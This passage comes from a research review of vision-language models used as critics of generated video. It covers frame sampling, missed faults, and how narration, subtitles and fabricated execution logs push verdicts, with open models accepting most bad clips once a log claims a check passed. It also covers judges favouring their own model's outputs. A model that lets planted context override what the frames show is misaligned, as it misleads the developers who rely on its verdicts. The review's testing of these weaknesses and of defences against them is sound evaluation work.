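The researchers also had another VLM write five answers to each question about the videos, then had each candidate critic pick the best one. Always taking the first answer gave 44% accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 48% with InternVL's picks and about 53% with picks from Qwen3-VL-32B, the model chosen for changed details. In a hand-labelled sample of 100 of the answering VLM's wrong answers, 73 had a wrong detail and only 3 denied the event.

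Those errors were in answers about recorded video, and a video generator may fail differently. Xu argues that generated clips rarely show an entirely different action and more often show the requested one half done. If so, a developer should test a critic on clips of half-done actions, preferably from the generator whose output the critic will filter.

### Faults that fall between frames

A critic cannot detect a fault that appears only in frames it never receives. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) points out that evenly spaced frames can include many near-identical images from a static shot and miss a fast event.

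In Xu's test, the critic sees 16 of each clip's 81 frames. If these include the first and last frames and are spaced as evenly as possible, four or five unseen frames lie between each neighbouring pair. The risk of missing a fault is easy to calculate if we assume that the fault lasts for a few consecutive frames and is equally likely to begin at any point where it fits in the clip.

| Length of fault | Duration | Chance that no sampled frame shows it |
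|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 0.06 s | 80% |
| 2 frames | 0.13 s | 63% |
| 3 frames | 0.19 s | 44% |
| 4 frames | 0.25 s | 26% |
| 5 frames | 0.31 s | 6% |
| 6 frames | 0.38 s | 0% |

A fault that lasts six frames or more always appears in at least one sampled frame, but one frame may not be enough to recognise it, since a hand passing through a table can look like a hand resting on it. A fault must last at least 11 frames, or about 0.7 seconds, to be certain to appear in two sampled frames.

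A critic falsely accepts a clip when a fault falls between two sampled frames, and falsely rejects one when a required event, such as a sip, falls there instead. Sparse sampling therefore does not explain why critics accepted Xu's near misses, unless the labels were wrong. No frame of a true near miss shows the sip, so a critic that accepts the clip has either misread a frame or assumed that the sip happened between two of them.

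If the number of sampled frames stays the same, longer clips have wider gaps between frames. *VAR-Q* (2026), which evaluates a way of running video generators with less memory, gives its VLM judge 12 frames from each clip. The frames are about 0.42 seconds apart in a five-second clip and 2.5 seconds apart in a 30-second clip. In the longer clip, a fault lasting 0.38 seconds would fall between the sampled frames about 85% of the time. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its evaluation, where sparse frames can miss brief errors or a task the robot completes late.

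Sampled frames can miss defects at the ends of a clip. *VAR-Q* takes its frames from the middle of 12 equal segments, which leaves out the first and last 1.25 seconds of a 30-second clip. The researchers did this deliberately because transition artifacts are more common at the ends, but a critic that filters clips would need to catch those artifacts. *From Video Review to Measurement* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes recorded robot videos that looked normal until the last frame or few frames turned green. A VLM that sampled the video itself could miss those frames. Adding the final frames to the input and telling the VLM how to treat them made the problem much easier to catch.

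However, sampling more frames does not always change the result. *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) scored the same generated videos with the same judge and prompt at 8, 4 and 2 frames per second. The scores varied only slightly, and the overall conclusions stayed the same. This is more reassuring for a benchmark that averages over many videos than for a filter. If only a few clips contain very brief faults, missing all of them barely changes the average score, but a filter may accept every one of those clips.

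Choghari and colleagues asked a VLM for a general pass-or-reject verdict on recorded robot demonstrations. When it saw only sparse frames, it accepted more of the good videos but missed most of the failures. When it saw whole videos, it caught more failures but rejected too many good videos. Without the exact rates, it is unclear whether the additional video helped the VLM tell good videos from failures or only made it stricter.

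### Looking where faults are likely

A system can take its limited number of frames from the parts of a clip where it expects faults, instead of spacing them evenly. Inbasekar and colleagues use 16 evenly spaced frames to check whether people, objects and scenes stay consistent, and about 12 closely spaced frames from the opening seconds to check for flicker and unnatural motion. They reason that faults in motion are most visible when an action begins. The check for flicker and motion cannot catch a fault that first appears late in the clip.

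In *Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose frames by motion. Their software computes optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. It smooths the result over time, finds the three strongest peaks of motion, and takes frames from around them. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of artifact in generated clips, using 10 frames per clip.

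| Sampling method | All artifacts | Appearance | Camera | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.4% | 75.2% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Evenly spaced | 80.0% | 84.9% | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| Around motion peaks | 84.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 81.9% |

Sampling around motion peaks improved accuracy by about five points for camera and motion artifacts and by about three for appearance. This fits the idea that evenly spaced frames are more likely to miss faults in movement. Because only accuracy is given, it is unclear whether the gain came from fewer false accepts or fewer false rejects. The method is also better at catching visible disturbances than events that fail to happen. If a woman is supposed to drink from a mug but only lifts it and then stands still, the motion peaks at the lift, and frames sampled around that peak may leave out the seconds when she should have drunk.

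A critic can also help choose its own frames. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video generators can solve visual tasks such as mazes and knots. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, first checks the clip for broken rules at 4 frames per second and lists any moments that need a closer look. The system then samples those moments at 8 frames per second, and the judge checks them again. At both rates, the judge sees at most 10 frames at a time (a "focus window"). A final step merges duplicate reports and counts the violations.

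The prompt also forbids the judge from inventing events between frames. If two objects might have collided in a gap, the judge must list the frames on either side for closer inspection, and it may report a collision only if a frame shows one. The same instruction could help with Xu's near misses, where the critic may be inferring a sip that the frames do not show, but He and colleagues did not test the instruction's effect separately.

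They did test the two sampling steps, by measuring how well the judge's scores matched human preferences between pairs of clips.

| Version of the judge | AUC | Pairs ordered as people ordered them |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.803 | 73.2% |
| Without the higher rate for flagged moments | 0.772 | 69.5% |
| Without the focus window | 0.753 | 68.3% |

With about 1,100 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so both steps probably help. Replacing Gemini with another model changed agreement more. The focus window mattered at least as much as the higher frame rate. Because the window limits how many frames the judge processes at once, its effect suggests that the judge made some errors because it missed evidence in a long series of frames, even though that evidence was in its input.

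At 4 frames per second, the two-stage search can also miss a fault shorter than a quarter of a second, because the fault can fall between frames and the system looks again only if a neighbouring frame seems suspicious. He et al. found lower agreement with people on physical manipulation (an AUC of 0.783) than on structured puzzles (0.851). They attribute this to subtle physical details that a judge working from sampled frames can easily miss.

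### Faults the critic receives and still misses

A person can find out which errors come from sampling by inspecting the exact frames the critic received. Weng and Huang had two annotators do this for their recorded videos, from which each model received 48 to 80 frames. The frames showed the evidence against the false statement in 90–92% of cases. Qwen3-VL-32B still got 36% of the changed-detail comparisons wrong after reasoning, and missing evidence could account for at most about 10 of those 36 percentage points.

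Shuffling the frames also had little effect on the models' direct verdicts. In Weng and Huang's test, it changed accuracy by at most 5.6 points for any model and kind of false statement. A model that makes so little use of order may recognise a mug, a hand and a face in the right frames without working out whether the woman drank before or after she put the mug down, and extra frames would not fix that.

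With 10 evenly spaced frames per clip of generated video, the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right about artifacts 55.6% of the time, and GPT-5 67.2%. The much smaller model that Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned reached 80% with the same sampling. This is indirect evidence that the frames contained a good deal of information that the untuned models did not use, though part of the gain may have come from learning which flaws the human annotators considered serious enough to count.

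Captions can also omit visible evidence, though *PhysVidBench* suggests that this is rare when a model writes several captions. Two annotators listed the physically relevant events in 120 generated clips and found 98.5% of those events in at least one of the clip's eight captions. This check does not count events that appear in the captions but not in the clips, which are the main danger with near misses.

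Still images avoid the sampling problem because the model receives the whole picture. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) generated images from 750 prompts and edited them to introduce errors, such as a shadow pointing towards the light or a glass that falls without breaking. People checked that each error was subtle but deserved a lower score. Four frontier VLMs then scored the original and edited images separately.

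With a basic prompt, 46% to 55% of the errors left the score unchanged, depending on the model. A changed score was only weak evidence of an error, because the models changed their scores for 45% to 54% of the errors and for 32% to 45% of the harmless edits. Asking for separate scores on specific aspects of the image reduced the share of undetected errors to between 33% and 47%. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect.

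An unchanged score does not necessarily mean a false accept, since a model could give both images a low score. The results still show that a VLM can overlook a fault in a single image that it receives in full. Khan and colleagues also found that, in some cases, the model described the error in its written justification but its score did not reflect it.

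## How text, logs and the clip's origin sway the verdict

A critic often receives more than the frames. Systems that automatically plan, generate and edit video keep a log of their steps, and some pass it to the critic together with the narration or subtitles. The log can establish whether the system wrote a plan before it called the generator, but not what happens in the clip, such as whether a woman drinks from her mug.

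To test whether text, logs or a clip's origin biases a critic, a tester can keep the frames fixed, change only a detail that is irrelevant to the requirement, and check whether the verdict changes. A critic that judges from the frames will give the same verdict every time.

### Narration, subtitles and logs

Xu ran this test on the 109 generated clips from the previous section, 50 good and 59 bad. The added text took one of three forms. Narration appeared as a transcript in the prompt. Subtitles showed the same narration in white on a black box at the bottom of every sampled frame. An execution log listed the plan, a generator call that returned "success", and a check that found all the requested events.

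In one version the text supported the requirement, and in the other it described the filler action, such as looking out of the window. Pairing a bad clip with supporting text tests whether the critic falsely accepts it. This table shows the share of bad clips that each critic accepted.

| Critic | No text | Supporting narration | Supporting subtitle | Supporting log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 37% | 19% | 78% |
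| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 47% | 54% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 17% | 10% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 15% | 27% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Contradicting text on a good clip tests for false rejects. The next table gives the share of good clips accepted.

| Critic | No text | Contradicting narration | Contradicting subtitle | Contradicting log |
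|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% | 84% | 82% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96% | 36% | 82% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82% | 42% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98% | 88% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88% | 94% | 88% | 88% |

The log had by far the largest effect on the three open models. Supporting narration and subtitles mostly failed to sway Qwen3-VL-32B, but it accepted 83% of the bad clips when given a supporting log and rejected every good one when given a contradicting log. Xu suspects, but did not test, that such models have learned from records of software agents that tool outputs are reliable. In video generation, "success" means only that the generator returned a file.

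Part of the log's effect came from an invented entry stating that a check had found the events. When Xu gave the critics a shorter log with only the request, the plan and the generator's success message, Qwen3-VL-8B still accepted 72% of 36 bad clips, but Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 25%. The plan is the same whether the generator succeeded or failed, so it cannot help a critic separate good clips from bad ones. A real checker's verdict carries information about the clip, and a critic would be right to give it some weight if the checker were accurate.

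Xu's description of the closed models as essentially unmoved fits their response to logs, but a supporting subtitle raised GPT-5.4-mini's false accepts from 7 to 16 of 59 clips. In Xu's test of whether two shots show the same person, a log note that the second shot used a new character made Claude Opus 5 reject 4 of 17 matching pairs, all of which it had accepted without the note. A note that the system had reused the same character made Qwen3-VL-8B accept all 17 mismatched pairs, up from 8.

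A change in threshold could explain most of these results. With a contradicting log, Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 62% of the good clips and 2% of the bad ones. Its sensitivity (d') was about 2.4, compared with 2.7 without text, while its threshold (c) rose from −0.40 to +0.87. With a supporting log, all three open models accepted every good clip, so d' is hard to estimate. But if Qwen3-VL-8B had kept its original d' while accepting 90% of the bad clips, it would have accepted nearly all the good ones, which is consistent with the result.

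### Why uncertain clips should move most

Xu explains the pattern with a model based on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the critic accepts. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance of accepting, and positive values mean a higher chance. Call the log-odds from the frames ℓ and suppose that the text adds a fixed amount w. If σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, the text changes the chance of accepting by

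σ(ℓ + w) − σ(ℓ).

Suppose w is 4. A near miss with ℓ = −2 has a 12% chance of passing without the text and an 88% chance with it. For a clip of something else entirely, with ℓ = −7, the chance rises from 0.1% to 5%. The effects differ because σ is steep near 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. The text raises the chance most when ℓ = −w/2, because the chance then moves from below 50% to equally far above it.

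Results on recorded video partly support this model. When Xu asked about a similar but wrong action in the recorded clips from the previous section, a supporting log raised false accepts from 15% to 35% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and by no more than seven percentage points for the two Qwen3 models. These increases are far smaller than those on the near misses, which fits the model if the recorded frames were clearer. But only the logs for the generated clips contained the invented check, which could also explain some of the difference.

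False rejects fit the model less well. A contradicting log cut the critics' acceptance rate for good recorded clips from 80–89% to 10–21%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 89% to 10%, a much larger drop than on the generated clips, even though the recorded actions were supposed to be unambiguous. The contradicting text may have had more effect on the recorded clips because it described a different action altogether.

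### Telling the critic to use only the frames

To reduce the influence of text, Xu added a paragraph telling the critic to judge only what was visible and to ignore narration, subtitles, logs and plans. With a supporting log, false accepts fell from 78% to 63% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 90% to 54% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 83% to 41% for Qwen3-VL-32B. These rates are still several times higher than without the log. The instruction helped even less when the log contradicted a good clip, and the three models accepted 68%, 10% and 14% of these clips, respectively.

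These results suggest the log may impair discrimination as well as shift the threshold. Under the new instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B had a d' of about 2.7 without text and 1.7 with a supporting log. The drop is about twice its standard error if we treat the two conditions as separate samples.

In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that make videos by writing code. They similarly told the VLM judges that claims on screen or in the narration are not evidence, and they wrote the requirements so that such claims could not satisfy them. For example, in a video of a machine that adds numbers with marbles, the marbles must produce the sum by visible contact, and a correct number on the screen is not enough. They did not compare the judges with and without these precautions, so the effect of the precautions is unknown.

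### Giving the critic only the relevant evidence

Xu's remedy is to withhold the irrelevant text, which Xu calls least-privilege judging. Whoever writes a requirement also marks what kind of evidence can settle it. The critic then receives only frames for a visual requirement and only the log for a requirement about the process. Log entries and narration in the prompt therefore cannot affect a visual verdict, whatever they contain and whichever model serves as the critic.

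Subtitles need another step because they are part of the picture. Software searches each sampled frame for text and blurs the areas it finds. Xu tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, and also tried a variant in which the critic first describes the frames and then judges from its description. Each cell gives the share of good clips accepted, then the share of bad clips accepted. (The rates without a subtitle differ slightly from those above, apparently because this test used fewer clips.)

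| Subtitle | Frames unchanged | Text blurred | Description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% / 14% | 97% / 14% | not reported |
| Supporting | 97% / 50% | 97% / 14% | 77% / 28% |
| Contradicting | 82% / 6% | 97% / 17% | 50% / 6% |

Blurring brought both rates back to about where they were without a subtitle. Having the model describe the frames first removed only some of the false accepts, because it read the subtitle while doing so. With this method, the model also rejected a fifth of the good clips when the subtitle was correct. A correct subtitle gives no reason to reject a good clip, so the descriptions probably left out the decisive event in some cases.

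Withholding the frames did little harm to judgements about how the clip was generated. On four such requirements, including whether the generator made 81 frames, Qwen3-VL-8B was 89–100% accurate with the log alone and 93–100% accurate with both the log and the frames. The main drawback Xu measured was that spending per clip tripled in the repair loop, because the system now regenerated clips it would previously have accepted.

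The method cannot correct mistakes the critic makes in judging the frames themselves, which is why 14% of the bad clips still passed. Blurring also cannot remove everything that gives away the plan, such as Xu's example of a generated whiteboard with the plan written on it. It would be the wrong choice when the requirement concerns text in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign. A critic that isn't given the log cannot use an accurate checker's verdict, so a developer who wants to use that verdict has to combine it with the critic's afterwards.

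### Irrelevant context with no consistent direction

Irrelevant material can also change verdicts without pushing them in any particular direction. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 VLMs on 200 English sentences, not on video. Each sentence contained a phrase that can be figurative or literal, such as "kick the bucket", and the model chose one of four labels for how the sentence used it. The sentence alone was enough to determine the correct label. The researchers then added an image of either the correct reading or the opposite one, and told the model to ignore it.

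Whether an image was present affected the labels more than what the image showed. Adding an image of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding an image of the wrong reading changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. Where the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the reading shown. Agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% in all three conditions, because about as many labels became right as became wrong.

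Xu's logs, by contrast, strongly shifted verdicts toward their content. One likely reason is that a log entry contains an explicit answer to the critic's question, while a picture of a bucket only hints at a reading. The four labels also allowed smaller changes than accept and reject do. Among the seven models that came closest to matching human annotators, 71% of the label differences between the two images were within the figurative labels or within the literal ones.

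The result suggests a gap in the evidence that closed models ignore logs. GPT-5.4-mini's false accept rate rose from 12% to 14% with a supporting log, a net change of one clip. More of its verdicts could have changed, with switches to accept and switches to reject mostly cancelling out. Counting the clips whose verdict changed would show whether this happened, but Xu reports only the totals.

### A preference for the more informative answer

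In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied VLMs that choose the better of two written answers to a question about a still image. Removing the image barely lowered agreement with human choices, which for GPT-4o fell from 66.5% to 65.5%.

The researchers traced this to what they call informativeness bias, a preference for answers with more explanation, facts or context, even when the image contradicts them. In one example, the judge was given a question about the name of a park and chose an answer that invented one over an answer that correctly said the name was not visible in the image. The same model answered correctly when asked the question directly. GPT-4o chose the right answer 85.3% of the time when that answer was also the more informative one, but only 26.3% when it was the less informative one.

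Its overall accuracy looked respectable because the more informative answer was wrong in only 32% of the pairs. If that answer had been wrong in half the pairs, accuracy would have been about 56%. Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explained only part of the gap between the two accuracies, which shrank from 59 to 45 points when Zou and colleagues used only pairs of similar length.

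In their remedy, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrections into one reference text, and compares the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 75.8% and its accuracy on the misleading pairs from 26.3% to 45.3%. A simpler version, in which the judge wrote its own answer first and used that as the reference, slightly lowered overall accuracy. It made the judge reject correct details that its own answer had left out, much as Xu's description-first critic rejected good clips.

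These figures come from choices between two texts, so they are not false accept rates for a critic that accepts or rejects a single clip. They do show that a VLM may correctly identify what an image shows and still base its judgement on the accompanying words.

### Does a critic favour its own family?

A model might favour its own output because a label identifies it as the source, or because of features of the output itself. In text judges, the label alone can cause this bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), language models rated the same selections about 4.9 on average when they were labelled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when they were labelled as another model's. The true source made almost no difference. A developer can prevent this effect by not telling the critic which generator made a clip.

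A VLM may favour its own work even when the source is hidden. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that all the VLMs it tested favoured their own image captions to some degree, GPT-4o relatively little and Gemini 2.5 Pro more strongly. Qwen models also tended to favour captions by other Qwen models. These findings may not apply to generated video, because captions are text and the VLM judging a video usually did not make it.

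*VibeVideoBench* provides the most direct measurement on video, and some of its judges were also contestants. Nine agent systems wrote code that rendered finished videos, and the judges scored each video from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had made it. Diao and colleagues took each judge's score for a system relative to that judge's own average, then subtracted the same figure for the other two judges. This removes general leniency and leaves the extra credit that a judge gave a particular system.

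| Judge | Extra credit for its own videos | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.03 | −0.05 to +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.16 | +0.09 to +0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.20 | +0.12 to +0.27 |

Two of the three judges favoured their own model, but they favoured or penalised other models by about as much. Gemini 4 Argon gave Claude Opus 5.5 an extra 0.21 points and marked GPT-5.6 Sol down by 0.32. Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored other weak systems leniently, which accounts for part of its self-preference.

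The other judges are not neutral either, so the study's human preferences are a useful check. People preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's videos less often than the judges did, which suggests that its more favorable rating of its own videos was unjustified. People preferred Gemini 3.8 Flash's videos more often than the judges did, so its more favorable rating of its own videos may have been closer to the truth.

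The preferences barely affected the ranking. Leaving out each judge's scores for its own model swapped only the last two systems, which had been almost tied. A filter could be more sensitive to these preferences. If an average bonus of 0.2 came from one video in five scoring a full point higher, and the extra point put each of those videos over the cutoff, the filter's acceptance rate for that system would rise by 20 percentage points.

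In *The Single-File Test* (2026), Gemini rated recordings of web pages written by various models, without being told which model wrote which page. It was more lenient than the human rater, but the sample was too small to show whether it favoured its own pages.

The models compared in these tests were language models that wrote code, whereas most generated clips come from dedicated video generators. *UniVBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, dismisses self-preference on the grounds that its generators and VLM judges differ in design and training data, but it does not test this assumption. The differences rule out a model judging its own output, but a judge could still prefer generators from the same company, which might share its training data or standards of quality.

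A visible watermark can also reveal where a clip came from. *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) asked VLMs whether videos of soft, close-up sounds were real or AI-generated. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 often noticed the default watermark of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and called the video fake because of it. The watermark is good evidence that a clip is generated, but it is irrelevant to whether the clip meets a requirement such as "the glass breaks". In *PhyDetEx*, VLMs judged physics more strictly when told that a clip was generated. A watermark might have the same effect, but *VideoASMR-Bench* did not test this.

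### Does a polished look help a bad clip?

The *PhysVidBench* benchmark paper raises the concern that critics are lenient towards sharp, realistic clips, while the *StoryEval* benchmark paper raises the concern that they are lenient towards blurry ones. Both could be right about different critics or different faults, but neither study varied a clip's sharpness while keeping its events the same.

The closest controlled evidence comes from still images. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting the brightness or tones of a generated image usually raised its score for matching the prompt by a few per cent. A beauty filter raised the scores from some judges and lowered them from others. These changes are small, and an average score does not show how many bad images would cross an acceptance threshold.

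Researchers could adapt this test to video by making a more polished copy of each good and bad clip, without changing the action, and comparing both error rates. They would also need to compare any effect of polish with a control, such as clips that are only re-encoded, because scores can differ even after a technical change that isn't meant to affect appearance. As a baseline for another experiment, Diao and colleagues re-encoded 30 videos without adding any defect and had Gemini 4 Argon judge them again. The average score rose by 0.12 points, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.22. They attribute the rise to noise in the judge's scores, although noise alone would seldom move the average that far.

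## Agreement with human raters

Papers often defend a VLM critic by reporting that it agrees with people. This can mean that the critic ranks video generators in the same order as people do, that its scores correlate with theirs, or that it gives the same verdict on the same clip. Agreement on rankings may be enough for a benchmark, but only agreement on individual verdicts supports using a critic as a filter, because a filter acts on one clip at a time.

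### A perfect ranking from poor verdicts

Suppose a critic accepts 70% of good clips and 40% of bad ones, whichever generator made them. The table shows what the critic would accept on average from 1,000 clips by each of three invented generators.

| Generator | Good clips, according to people | Good clips accepted | Bad clips accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 420 | 160 | 580 |
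| B | 400 | 280 | 240 | 520 |
| C | 200 | 140 | 320 | 460 |

The critic ranks the three generators correctly, and its acceptance rates have a correlation of 1 with the human rates. Yet 36% of its verdicts are wrong, and 70% of the clips it accepts from generator C are bad. Across all three generators, filtering raises the share of good clips only from 40% to 54%.

The ranking comes out right because errors that affect every generator equally cancel out. If p is the share of a generator's clips that are good, b the share of good clips accepted and a the false accept rate, the critic accepts a fraction

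pb + (1 − p)a = a + p(b − a)

of the generator's clips. This fraction grows with p whenever b is larger than a. Given enough clips, any critic that does slightly better than chance will therefore rank the generators correctly, as long as its error rates are the same for all of them.

A critic can match the human totals without judging the quality of any clip. If human raters accepted 60% of generator A's clips, 40% of B's and 20% of C's, a critic could recognise each generator by its visual style and accept the same percentage of its clips at random. Its acceptance rates and its ranking of the generators would match the human ones exactly, but within each generator, the clips it accepted would on average be no better than the ones it rejected.

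### Rankings of generators

The perfect rank correlation in *WORLDJEN* is between two rankings of six video generators, one based on human votes and the other on a VLM judge's scores. Inbasekar and colleagues made 300 clips, one from each generator for each of 50 prompts. Seven annotators compared clips made from the same prompt and cast 2,696 votes on which was better, covering all 750 possible pairs. A Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each generator's strength from its wins and losses, turned the votes into a ranking. Applying the same model to the judge's scores gave the same order.

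Six generators can be ordered in 720 ways, so a random order would match the human one with probability 1/720, or 0.0014, which is the paper's p-value. The match is therefore unlikely to be luck. However, the generators ranged from the commercial Veo 3.1 Fast to a version of Wan 2.1 with only 1.3 billion parameters, and large differences in quality are easier to rank. Inbasekar and colleagues interpret the result as agreement on three tiers of quality. The result is also weak evidence of agreement on single clips, because each generator's position depends on 50 prompts.

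Agreement with human raters is even weaker evidence when only two systems are compared, because a random choice would match the human preference half the time. Park, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, studied generators that let a user change the prompt while the video is being made. They had a VLM judge whether the video followed the change, such as a white bear turning black, and found that one existing generator failed to make 80% of the requested changes and another failed to make 64%. Their own method raised the average success rate on changes to a single attribute from 21% to 58%. Participants in a user study also preferred the new method, giving it an overall preference score of 70.7%.

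The effect of changing the judge is clearest in a study of rendered scenes, not generated video. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIME*, built a system that moves a robot's camera to get a view that a person has asked for, such as the painting in the living room. They tested it in photorealistic 3D models of homes. A VLM judged individual frames along the camera's path, and the path counted as a success if the VLM accepted any of them. (When the request was to approach an object, the camera also had to pass a distance check.) Four VLMs judged the same paths from LIME and four rival methods, with these success rates:

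| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 47.8% | 52.0% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| VG-AVS | 24.5% | 26.1% | 52.0% | 50.4% |
| JanusVLN | 21.9% | 26.6% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| Uni-NaVid | 11.8% | 15.1% | 49.6% | 46.1% |
| VLMnav | 4.0% | 6.1% | 29.9% | 36.0% |

LIME ranked first with all four judges, and only second place varied. The success rates themselves differed widely. Compared with Gemini, Qwen3-VL-8B gave JanusVLN a success rate 2.6 times as high, and Qwen3-VL-32B gave VLMnav one nine times as high. Any of the four judges could therefore be used to identify the best method, but not to keep only the successful paths.

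Two judges can agree because both are too lenient. The two Qwen models gave similar success rates, but on average they passed 52% of the paths, while Gemini passed 22%, and Gemini was already more lenient than people in a smaller check. If 22% of the paths were truly successful, each Qwen model must have accepted at least 38% of the failures, even if it accepted every success. Counting a path as successful after a single accepted frame probably made the leniency worse, because every extra frame gives the judge another chance to accept a failure.

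### Scores for individual clips

A constant difference between two sets of scores does not affect their correlation, so GPT-4o's inflated scores in *RoboWorld* could still correlate almost perfectly with real results. Comparing clips in pairs also does not show whether either clip is good enough to accept.

He et al. also repeated their comparison with human preferences after replacing the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with three other VLMs in a similar price range.

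| Judge | AUC | Pairs ordered as people ordered them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.803 | 73.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.690 | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.624 | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.478 | 47.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing, since its score of 47.9% is within about one and a half standard errors of 50%. The evaluation procedure was the same for the other models, so checking a procedure against human raters with one model does not validate it for a cheaper or newer one. The comparison covers only inexpensive models, and the prompts may suit Gemini 3 Flash better than the others if He and colleagues developed them with that model.

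Even the best judge ranked more than a quarter of the pairs differently from people. Some of those pairs were probably close calls, which matter little to a filter if both clips are clearly good or clearly bad. But the AUC in this table measures preferences between clips, so neither column can be converted into a false accept rate.

### Verdicts on the same clip

*ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video generators show the accidents that risky actions can cause. In one case, a robot drops frozen food into hot oil, which should splatter violently and may catch fire. Three annotators checked whether each clip preserved the starting conditions, whether the robot carried out the risky action, and whether the documented consequence followed with the right severity. The researchers then had two versions of Gemini make the same checks on 5,454 clips, one for each combination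 of generator and test case, and compared the models with the annotators on each check.

| Check | Gemini 3.0 Pro: accuracy, kappa | Gemini 3.1 Pro: accuracy, kappa | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 88.1%, 0.76 | 90.5%, 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Risky action | 86.5%, 0.69 | 89.6%, 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Consequence | 80.6%, 0.46 | 85.6%, 0.51 | 0.72 |

The newer model agreed with people more often on every check, but less often than people agreed with one another. The human kappa for the consequence is weighted to give partial credit for similar severity scores, so it is not directly comparable with Gemini's.

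Lai and colleagues also used Gemini 3.0 Pro as a screen, which passed a clip only if Gemini accepted both the starting conditions and the action. Annotators judged that 1,986 clips met both requirements, but Gemini passed only 1,189. Even if every clip it passed was good, it rejected 40% of the good clips. A developer would not expect such a high false reject rate from the accuracies of 88.1% and 86.5% alone. The rate is high because the screen fails a clip if either check fails, and because Gemini tended to err by rejecting.

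The ranking of the six generators was nevertheless unchanged. For each generator, Gemini passed 55% to 62% as many clips as people did, so its strictness affected all of them about equally, as in the invented example. When Gemini screened the clips and people scored the consequences of those that passed, Veo 3.1's overall score fell from 0.500 to 0.388. That drop is larger than the 0.07 gap between the two best generators, but the runner-up's score fell too. When Gemini 3.1 Pro screened the clips instead, no generator's score fell by more than 0.037.

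A critic can do better when it only has to identify the outcome of an event. *CaliBench*, by Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), tests whether video generators reproduce the odds of random events, such as the roll of a die or the path of a ball through rows of pegs. Gemini 3.1 Pro labels each clip with its outcome, such as the number on the die, or with "null" if the clip has no clear outcome. Sadeghi and colleagues compared the majority label from three runs with human labels on 162 clips.

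The answers matched on 152 of the 162 clips (93.8%). If we count a readable outcome as an accept and "null" as a reject, Gemini falsely rejected 4 of 107 good clips (3.7%) and falsely accepted 4 of 55 bad ones (7.3%). In the other two mismatches, it reported the wrong outcome. With only 55 bad clips, the actual rate of false accepts could be from about 2% to 18%.

The prompts probably made the task easier by listing specific reasons to answer "null", such as a roulette ball resting outside the numbered pockets. The researchers had collected these reasons from failures they saw while developing the prompts. Most of the false accepts involved small rendering faults, including two playing cards that showed conflicting suits. A clip with a readable outcome can still be physically impossible, so these error rates apply only to filtering for readable outcomes, not for realistic motion.

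### Why kappa falls when most clips are alike

High agreement with human raters does not always show that a critic can tell valid clips from invalid ones. In the double-pendulum scene of *CaliBench*, a clip had no valid outcome if the generator bent or broke the pendulum. The human annotator found a valid outcome in only 2 of 18 clips, and Gemini answered "null" (no valid outcome) for all 18. Gemini therefore agreed with the annotator on 89% of the clips, but so would a program that always answered "null". Kappa is zero because the agreement expected by chance is also 89%.

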